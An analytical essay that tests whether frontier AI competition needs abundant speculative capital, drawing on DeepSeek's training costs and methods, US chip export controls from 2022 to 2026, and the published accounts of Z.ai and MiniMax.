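# Chinese AI labs as a test of whether frontier competition needs abundant speculative capital

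## The claim under test and what would count against it

A handful of companies compete at the frontier of AI, where the most capable models are built. The leaders are all American. They are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the American side has spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Google can draw on the profits of its search business. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mostly on speculative capital, which is money invested mainly in the hope of a large rise in value, when current profits are too small to justify the price. Several Chinese companies have meanwhile stayed within about a year of the frontier with far less money and restricted access to advanced chips.

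People often cite six Chinese companies as evidence that the AI race does not need abundant investment. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, and MiniMax are start-ups that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Qwen team works inside the e-commerce group Alibaba, and Meituan is best known for delivering food. The evidence became harder to interpret in 2026, when some of these companies began raising very large sums. If labs cannot compete without speculative capital, a crash in AI shares would probably slow the race, but it might do much less if they can.

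### Why people tie the race to investors' money

The usual argument starts from compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, treats the fact that more compute builds better models as the main lesson of the past decade. A lab has to pay for that compute long before it knows whether the resulting model will sell. Epoch AI also identifies research costs as the main reason AI companies do not yet make a profit. So a lab without a rich owner needs somebody to cover years of losses, and those willing to are mostly investors betting on a very large payoff. OpenAI's Stargate plan, for example, aims to put $500 billion into infrastructure over four years (Zhao, *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*, 2026).

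That view easily leads to the belief that whoever spends most will stay ahead. Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reports that investors had to reconsider this belief in July 2026, when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value. The loss is some evidence of what investors had assumed, but little evidence of whether they were right.

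The technology specialist Alvin Graylin drew a stronger conclusion when speaking to DW that month. He called American AI a major bubble, ripe for correction within three to twelve months, and said that Chinese labs build comparable models for a tenth of the cost. That comparison depends heavily on whether "cost" means the cost of one successful training run or everything a lab spent to get there, which can be many times more.

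### Three claims and what each predicts

The *necessity claim* is that a lab cannot compete near the frontier without abundant speculative capital. The weaker *acceleration claim* is that such capital makes the race faster, though labs could still run it with less. The *dependence explanation* is that poorer labs keep up because richer labs pay to discover what works, including the dead ends, and the poorer labs can then match their results cheaply. They can rebuild methods from public information, hire people who know them, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

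The table shows what to expect from a lab with little money under each view. Lag is the time between a leading model and a follower reaching the same level of capability.

| | Lag | Pace of release | When money becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity claim | Grows past a year and keeps growing | Frontier models become rare, and labs turn to narrower products | Only the labs that get it return to the frontier |
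| Acceleration claim | May stay under a year, but is longer than it would be with more money | Slower than the lab could manage with more money | Labs spend it on compute, and the lag shrinks |
| Dependence explanation | Fairly steady, and seldom shorter than the time it takes to copy and train | Bunched in the months after a leader's breakthrough | Little change, unless the lab pays for exploration of its own |

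The claim that abundant speculative capital is necessary is the easiest to refute, since one clear exception would be enough. That exception would have to be a lab that stayed within a year of the leaders through several generations of models without such capital. One good model would not be enough, because a lab can tune a model to popular benchmarks, and a breakthrough in method may close the gap for only a few months.

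The claim also depends on how "abundant" and "speculative" are defined. If "abundant" means whatever the surviving labs turned out to have, no case could count against the claim. It is better measured against what the leading labs spend at the same time. A lab that spends a tenth as much is a real test, but one that spends half as much is a weak test. A lab with plenty of money from its owner's profits would also refute the claim, because that money isn't speculative, but the race might still need a great deal of money of some kind.

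Testing the acceleration claim requires comparing labs before and after the break in 2026. If money speeds a lab up, its lag should shrink, or its releases should come faster, some months after the money arrives. A lab's decision to accept money is only weak evidence, because it shows that managers expect the money to be useful, perhaps for salaries or for *serving* (running finished models for users, which also takes a lot of chips). What the lab buys with the money is more informative. But the lab still has to obtain chips, run experiments and train a model before any improvement shows, so money raised in the second half of 2026 may not have had time to matter.

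The dependence explanation is harder to test because it fits much of the same evidence as the acceleration claim. Under either, a poorly funded lab could trail by several months more or less indefinitely. The two differ on timing and on which labs borrow from which. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need a training run of perhaps three months to use it, and the rival would move on in the meantime. A lab that depends on the leaders should therefore rarely be less than about three months behind. A Chinese lab reaching an important capability first would count against the explanation, as would American labs regularly adopting methods from Chinese ones.

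The main complication is probably that what one lab needs may differ from what the whole race needs. If DeepSeek kept up on a hedge fund's profits, then a lab can compete without speculative capital. But the race as a whole might still need it, because DeepSeek may have built on discoveries that American investors paid for, and without those investors the discoveries might have come years later. The Chinese cases are therefore direct evidence about a single lab's needs, but they are evidence about the whole race only to the extent that dependence on those discoveries explains little or none of the labs' success.

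### Where the money comes from

Labs live on four kinds of money, which differ in how patient they are and in what the giver wants back.

Profits from a founder or parent company paid for DeepSeek's early models, Qwen and Meituan's work. Such an owner doesn't have to persuade outsiders that a payoff is near, but is also free to lose interest. The sums can be large. Zhao gives an estimate of $21 billion for the 2025 investment in AI infrastructure by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and reports that Alibaba announced a three-year plan of 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in February of that year.

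Venture capital is the clearest example of speculative capital. Private investors buy stakes in young companies, expecting many to fail and a few to repay them many times over. Public share sales are also speculative when the share price is very high relative to profits, as it usually is for a young AI company. Zhipu AI and MiniMax together raised just under $1.2 billion through such sales in January 2026. Listed companies also have to publish their accounts, which makes their funding easier to study.

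State funds are a separate case because a government may want capability or self-reliance more than a return. China's third national chip fund has registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), and local governments issue vouchers that cover up to 80% of a company's cloud computing costs. But Chinese government guidance funds have historically paid out only about half of their capital, according to a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Zhao cites. Still, a lab that trains on subsidised compute pays less than the compute really cost, so when a Chinese lab publishes a low training cost, the figure may leave out the subsidy.

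The best-known measure of the gap between American and Chinese AI funding covers private investment. By Zhao's figures, American AI start-ups received about $109.1 billion in 2024 and Chinese ones about $9.3 billion, a ratio of nearly twelve to one. These figures leave out what large companies spend from their own earnings, which is a serious omission for China. ByteDance's estimated spending in 2025 was more than twice what all Chinese AI start-ups had raised the year before.

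Adding corporate money does not close the gap, however, because large American companies also spend more. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency for capital spending of more than $400 billion by five major technology companies in 2025, which was expected to rise another 75% in 2026. ByteDance's $21 billion and a third of Alibaba's plan total about $39 billion, so the ratio is again roughly ten to one, though the two groups of companies do not match and neither figure covers AI alone. The corporate figures also complicate the American side of the comparison, because much of the money comes from highly profitable firms that would have a good deal to spend even if investors lost interest in AI.

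For the labs themselves, compute spending is a better measure. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. The roughly tenfold gap comes from this comparison, which covers independent start-ups. Alibaba, which has its own cloud business, is presumably less constrained.

### What a model costs to train

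Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, by Gordon's conversion. A model is a network made up of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. Many Chinese labs release "open-weight" models, meaning that they publish the finished parameters for anyone to download and run.

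In the simplest design, a model uses every parameter to process every token. In a *mixture of experts*, much of the network is divided into separate blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on any one token, as Zhao notes. The unused parameters still take up memory but add almost nothing to the arithmetic.

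That arithmetic is what a lab pays for. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, and a standard rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. For each token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, which adds four. A second formula turns the total into money:

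cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × share of peak achieved) × price per chip-hour

The speed has to be in FLOP per hour so that the division gives chip-hours. The share of peak speed achieved is well below 100% in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

By the first formula, training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for this kind of work, so a lab that achieves 40% of the peak gets about 4 × 10¹⁴ from each chip. The run then takes about 1.7 million chip-hours, or five weeks on 2,000 chips, and costs $3.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. A model that used all of its 700 billion parameters on every token would cost about $58 million to train on the same data, though it would probably be stronger.

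These are prices for a *final training run*, the run that produces the released model. A lab's *R&D compute* also includes the smaller experiments, failed runs and abandoned ideas that came before it. Neither formula captures that total unless someone adds up every run, and neither includes salaries or data. Epoch AI reports that AI labs spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, and that this includes MiniMax and Zhipu AI as well as rich labs. DeepSeek's low reported cost covers a final run, so comparing it with an American lab's annual budget shows little. The finding is also some evidence against a strong version of the dependence explanation, because poorer labs that could simply copy what works would have much less reason to spend so heavily on experiments.

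### The export controls, October 2022 to December 2026

US export controls limit which chips a Chinese lab can buy, so it cannot turn money into compute on the terms the cost formula suggests. A lab that keeps up with little money is stronger evidence against the necessity claim if it also has worse chips, while a lab that falls behind is weaker evidence for the claim, because it may have had the money but been unable to buy the chips it needed. The chip shortage could also make new money in 2026 seem to do little for a lab's pace.

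The controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of Nvidia's two leading models, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that Nvidia slowed the connection between chips to 400 gigabytes per second. In the cost formula, the slower connection mainly reduced the share of peak speed that a lab could achieve in a large run, and clever engineering could recover some of the loss.

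A year later, in October 2023, BIS restricted the A800 and H800 as well (Caixin Global, 2025). By then the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, and DeepSeek later used H800 and H20 chips for most of the training of the models that made it well known. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, is an H100 with fewer cores but fast memory, which makes it slow for training and fairly good for serving models.

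Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia 2025). In August the US government approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds, but by then the Chinese government was reportedly telling Chinese firms not to buy the chip (Energy Daily). In its annual report of February 2026, Nvidia reported only about $60 million in revenue under the August licences.

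The largest loosening of US export controls came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip in the same class as the H100 but with more memory, in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a rule of 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. Because the chips had to enter the country for testing, the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff.

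On 14 July a Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also required import licences, and it did not let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and the internet company Tencent until August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company had a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Sales then picked up, and on 17 November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its third quarter. It also said that it was no longer shipping the chips there and left them out of its forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

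Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips end up, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. BIS (2026) restated the requirement in May 2026. But a Chinese lab could still rent time on chips owned by a foreign company, in Malaysia for instance.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved against that too. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, and chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Tang reports that the rule took effect immediately, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay.

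Smuggling is the remaining route, and the hardest to measure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) asserts that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed into China. It also quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have taken place in data centres abroad. The article does not describe the signs, so its claim about every leading model is somewhat doubtful. If it is even partly right, some Chinese labs had better hardware than the official history of the controls suggests, and probably paid more for it than their published costs indicate.

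## DeepSeek's V3 and R1, paid for by a hedge fund

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose chat model, in December 2024. R1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, followed on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the best American models then available, and no outside investor had paid for either. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million. That figure alarmed investors in chip companies that January, and people have argued about it since.

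### High-Flyer's money and chips

DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2015 to trade by computer model. The fund had grown to about 100 billion yuan by 2021, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with Liang. In 2019 it set up an AI company and built a cluster of 1,100 chips for about 200 million yuan. In 2021 it spent 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) on a second cluster, with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, which it could buy freely because export controls had not yet begun. By 2023 at most five Chinese companies had more than 10,000 such chips.

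Liang told Yu that High-Flyer needed only a few cards for trading, and compared buying a cluster of that size to a family buying a piano because they can afford one and are eager to play it. Acquaintances did not take the plan seriously. One business partner, whom Fortune (2025) quotes from the Financial Times, had thought that only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do it.

Liang looked for outside money when he set up DeepSeek in May 2023. But the venture capitalists he talked to wanted products soon and a way to sell their stakes, and he concluded that they were unlikely to fund a lab that put research first. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also attributes the self-funding to investors' lack of interest in a company with no business model. So DeepSeek did without speculative capital partly because it was hard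 to get. High-Flyer's research budget paid for the lab instead, and Liang said the fund could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year. He said that copying a model from published papers took only a few tries, but original research needed many experiments and so cost more, and he could offer no commercial reason for doing it.

By July 2024 Liang saw the ban on shipments of advanced chips as DeepSeek's problem. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The US had restricted the H800 nine months earlier. Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, because they were half as efficient in model design and training methods and half as efficient in their use of data. He had no plans to raise money in the short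 term, and argued that if more investment meant more innovation, the big firms would already have monopolised it.

Someone who owns a billion-yuan cluster can easily say that money isn't the problem, but the remark still bears on the acceleration claim. If chips were the real limit in 2024, outside investment would have done little to speed up DeepSeek. The company didn't take outside investors until 2026.

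### The $5.6 million run

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost by stage, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (predicting the next token in a huge body of text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to passages of up to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
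| Post-training (turning the model into a useful assistant) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The formula for training compute can be used to check DeepSeek's reported chip-hours. Six operations × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip. Epoch AI put the H800's peak at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for the kind of arithmetic DeepSeek used, so the run achieved about 23% of the peak. This is within the 15% to 35% that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training in its own cost estimates. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported the cost, and thought the better question was why the run had not been cheaper.

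Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, used more general formulas to estimate that training V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. The close match is partly luck, because Press assumes that DeepSeek trained mostly on passages of 32,000 tokens, when pre-training used passages of about 4,000. But Press is probably right that V3 follows the usual relationship between a model's size and the compute needed to train it.

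V3 did get unusually good results from that compute. Epoch AI points out that Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much and did significantly worse on benchmarks.

### How the design saved compute

Most of the saving in arithmetic came from the mixture of experts. Of V3's 61 layers, 58 each contain 256 small experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The routing component scores how well each of the 256 suits the token, picks the top eight and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 therefore uses only about one in eighteen of its parameters for each token.

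A few experts can end up with most of the tokens, so the chips that hold them fall behind while the others sit idle. Labs usually correct this with a penalty during training, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score, which affects only which experts the router picks. After every training step, the adjustment went down slightly for experts with too many tokens and up for those with too few.

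Compressed attention memory saves compute mainly after pre-training. To predict the next token, a model compares the current token with all the earlier ones, a process called attention. It keeps two lists of numbers in memory for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them. In the standard design, with V3's dimensions, those lists would hold 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's *multi-head latent attention* (MLA) stores 576: a compressed list of 512, from which the model can reconstruct what it needs, and 64 more that carry information about the token's position. Other labs already had designs that saved memory with some loss of quality, so DeepSeek's practical advantage was smaller than its advantage over the standard design. Storing less for each conversation lets a chip handle more of them at once, which makes serving cheaper. It also helps with the reinforcement learning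 behind R1, during which the model writes a great deal of text.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory the numbers take up and in theory doubles the speed. But eight bits can represent only 256 different values. The standard practice is to scale a whole table of numbers to fit the available range, so one unusually large number can push the rest towards zero. DeepSeek used separate scales for small groups, such as one for every 128 values passed between layers, so that an outlier affects only its own group.

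The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals. It kept sensitive parts of the network, such as attention and the router, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error with 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit.

The H800's slow connections were a bigger problem, because a mixture of experts depends heavily on communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so nearly every token had to travel to other chips and back in each of those layers. Epoch AI calculated that just delivering the tokens to their experts could take 11 days if everything went over the network between machines. With the return journeys and the second pass that training requires, communication alone could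 take longer than the whole 55-day run.

DeepSeek's main remedy was DualPipe, an algorithm that splits the work into chunks and pairs them, so that a chip computes on one chunk while data for the other is in transit. The company also sent each token to at most four machines and used the faster links inside each machine to carry it the rest of the way. These measures tied up 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, which did nothing but move data.

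Some of these techniques were in use before December 2024. DeepSeek had already used its mixture of experts and MLA in V2, released that May, and Patel and colleagues note that leading American labs had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time.

### What reinforcement learning added

R1 starts from V3's pre-trained base. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and training makes the successful ones more likely. As DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it chose problems with answers that a program can check, such as maths questions with a definite result and coding tasks with test cases. The model writes 16 answers to each question. An answer earns a reward for being correct and another for following the required format, and training compares it with the rest of its group:

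advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, the rest earn 0, and the format reward is the same for all. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at once. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. An older and more common method uses a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict rewards. Using the group average instead saves the computing power that network would need.

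Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also became much longer, with more checking and backtracking. This version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples before another round of reinforcement learning. It then trained the base model on about 800,000 samples, most of them correct solutions from that round, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

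DeepSeek gave no cost for this work in January 2025. That September, in a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*, it reported a cost of $294,000, according to CTV News, and said that R1 had trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, those 80 hours come to about $82,000. *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!* gives a further 198 hours for R1-Zero, which brings the total to about $285,000, nearly all of the reported cost.

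In January, Epoch AI had estimated that training R1 cost about $1 million, assuming that the model wrote far more answers per step than it did. Patel and colleagues had taken DeepSeek's silence about R1's compute as a sign that it owned more chips than it disclosed. If the later figure is accurate, R1's training used only about a twentieth as many chip-hours as V3's, which weakens that inference.

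### What the figures leave out

The reported training costs of V3 and R1 add up to about $5.9 million. The main omission, which DeepSeek disclosed in its technical report on V3, is the cost of earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that hundreds of experiments preceded the final run. Allen also said that the figure left out post-training, which is not quite right, since it includes $10,000 for that stage. But during post-training DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1-series model, and the figure does not include the cost of making that model.

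Some of the experiments left out of the bill were large. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model similar to V2 on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. V2 has 21 billion active parameters, so by the formula each run took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the pair used nearly 8% as much compute as V3's pre-training. Thirteen comparisons of that size would double the bill, and any failed runs would add to it.

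The cost of V3's final run also excludes salaries. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek has about 150 staff, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. If all 150 earned $100,000, salaries would total $15 million a year, nearly three times the cost of the final run.

Finally, the $2 rate covers only the hours the run used. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so somebody had to buy all 2,048 chips before training could start, along with the chips for experiments and serving users.

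### Estimates of the total

Patel and colleagues are confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips by January 2025. They also estimate that its servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. They base these estimates on their belief that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. They think about 10,000 of these were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, with many more H20s on order.

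The two hardware figures are far apart, possibly because they cover different chips. A total of $1.6 billion for 50,000 chips works out to $32,000 each. At that price, the H800s and H100s alone would cost $640 million, so the larger figure may include H20s that had not yet arrived.

These estimates are fairly uncertain. Patel and colleagues present the chip counts as beliefs and refer readers to SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market. ChinaTalk also gives a figure of 50,000 but attributes it to Patel, so it isn't a second source. High-Flyer shared the chips with DeepSeek, so some of the cost belongs to its trading business.

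The H100s are especially contentious because of the export controls. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of them since the controls began, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek acknowledged in the Nature paper that it owned A100s and had used them with a smaller model to prepare for R1.

The two sides of the dispute are mostly measuring different things. The $5.6 million is a credible price for V3's final run, and several hundred million dollars is a plausible price for the hardware behind a lab that could carry it out. Even $500 million is about 90 times the cost of that run, and $1.6 billion is about a sixth of what all Chinese AI start-ups raised from private investors in 2024.

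### How DeepSeek compared with the American labs

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares V3's cost with estimates of what American companies spent on compute for their own training runs: $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These estimates are 14 to 34 times V3's cost.

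But all three models are older, and training gets cheaper quickly. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and at that rate its run would have cost about $7 million by December 2024. Llama 3.1 was only five months older than V3, so the same trend lowers its cost only to about $95 million, leaving a larger gap with V3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which performed about as well as V3, cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Patel and colleagues. So V3's final run was probably several times cheaper than those of similar models from the same year, and perhaps more than ten times cheaper than some.

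Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the 4 × 10²⁵ it estimates for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning stage of training. OpenAI has confirmed neither assumption. o1 scored higher than R1 on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek published scores for both models.

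R1 matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1 was announced in September 2024, but by then OpenAI had already shown results from o3, a much stronger successor. Epoch AI compared V3 with American base models and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind in efficiency.

### The necessity claim in early 2025

DeepSeek got near the frontier without outside investors and with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. High-Flyer's profits were not speculative capital in any useful sense, since Liang could not offer a business case for spending them. This is a serious problem for the claim that frontier competition needs abundant speculative capital, but clearly refuting it would take a lab that stayed near the frontier through several generations of models. V3 and R1 share a base and came out a month apart, so they count as little more than one generation. Patel and colleagues thought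 DeepSeek had caught up with o1 so quickly because early gains in reasoning were cheap, and they expected the lag to grow as labs learned to spend more on reasoning.

The case is much weaker evidence that a lab can do without money altogether. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s while it still could, and if SemiAnalysis is roughly right, hardware spending later passed half a billion dollars. Few start-ups have an owner who will pay for that. Without High-Flyer's money, Liang would have depended on the venture capitalists who had doubts about funding research. R1 also came four months after OpenAI had used its investors' money to show that training a model to reason was worthwhile. DeepSeek might have built R1 without that example, but its success doesn't show whether it would have.

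## Z.ai and MiniMax, whose accounts are public

Z.ai and MiniMax relied mainly on venture capital, with no hedge fund to finance them, until they listed in Hong Kong, Z.ai on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax a day later. Their published accounts leave much less guesswork about their spending than there is about DeepSeek's. The accounts also cover several lean years before the break in 2026 and the few months after it, when investors gave the two companies billions of dollars.

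Z.ai makes the GLM models and began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University (Mo and Chen, 2026, *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*). In 2025 it earned nearly three-quarters of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. MiniMax, in Shanghai, has a more varied business that includes chatbot apps and a video generator called Hailuo as well as language models. It earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China.

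### What the two labs earned and lost

The MiniMax figures below come from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The Z.ai figures come from its own *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which it published under its former registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. In mid-2026 a dollar bought about 6.8 yuan.

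| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, $ million | | | |
| Revenue | 31 | 79 | 117 |
| R&D spending | 189 | 253 | 297 |
| Reported loss | 465 | 1,872 | 358 |
| Adjusted loss | 244 | 251 | 293 |
| Cash and short-term investments at end of period | 881 | 1,050 | 1,323 |
| Z.ai, million yuan | | | |
| Revenue | 312 | 724 | 954 |
| R&D spending | 2,195 | 3,180 | 2,131 |
| Reported loss | 2,958 | 4,718 | 2,072 |
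| Adjusted loss | 2,466 | 3,182 | 1,964 |
| Cash at end of period | 2,269 | 2,259 | 3,994 |

Most of MiniMax's reported loss for 2025 involved no cash. Its early investors held preferred shares that they could ask the company to buy back, so the accounts treated those shares as a debt that grew whenever MiniMax's estimated value rose. This growth accounted for $1.59 billion of the loss. The adjusted loss excludes it, along with pay in shares and listing costs, and is a better guide to how fast the company was using up money. Z.ai's accounts for 2025 contain a similar item of 937 million yuan.

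Z.ai was in a weaker position than MiniMax. At the rate of its adjusted loss in 2025, Z.ai's year-end cash would have lasted eight or nine months, while MiniMax had enough for about four years. Z.ai's directors justified treating the company as a going concern partly by pointing to the January listing and to 5.2 billion yuan of unused bank credit. The company probably couldn't have carried on for long without new money. Some of that money came from bank loans, which are not speculative capital in the usual sense and which rose from 690 million yuan to 2.2 billion in the first half of 2026.

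MiniMax's accounts suggest that it took in around $1.6 billion before it listed, nearly all of it from investors. Its adjusted losses for 2022 to 2025 add up to $596 million, and it still had $1.05 billion left.

Most of Z.ai's spending went on research. Its R&D spending rose from 84 million yuan in 2022 to 3.18 billion in 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026). GF Securities' brokerage report *深耕 AI 大模型领域，各场景落地拓展业务边界* (2026) shows that the fees Z.ai paid for computing grew from 20 million yuan in 2022 to 1.15 billion in the first half of 2025, when they made up about 72% of R&D spending.

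### How much of the computing went into finished models

Denain and Wu (2026) used the listing documents to estimate how much each lab spent on the final runs that produced its released models. Epoch AI published their study, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, in March. They took total R&D compute spending directly from the documents, for the year to September 2025 at MiniMax and the year to June 2025 at Z.ai. They compared it with the cost of the final runs for models released over a twelve-month period starting one quarter later, because a lab pays for a model some months before it comes out.

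Neither company reports the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it with the cost formula from estimates of each model's training FLOP, mostly taken from Epoch AI's database. They assumed both labs used Nvidia's H800, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic. For MiniMax-M2, the only model in the sample trained with 8-bit numbers, they used the chip's higher 8-bit peak.

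They estimate that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00 and that most training runs at 15% to 35% of peak speed. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time writing text. The main text gives a range of 5% to 20% for that stage, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%.

Within these ranges, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs from about $1.2 million, at the low price and high speed, to about $5.6 million, at the high price and low speed. To account for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times. Each time, they drew a price and a share of peak speed at random, mostly from within the ranges, and applied them to all the models. Where a lab had published too little to determine a model's FLOP, they drew that from a range as well.

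| | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. "Everything else" covers experiments, failed runs, generating training data, and models that were never released. OpenAI does not publish these figures, so its row uses an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. All shares are of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the cost, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

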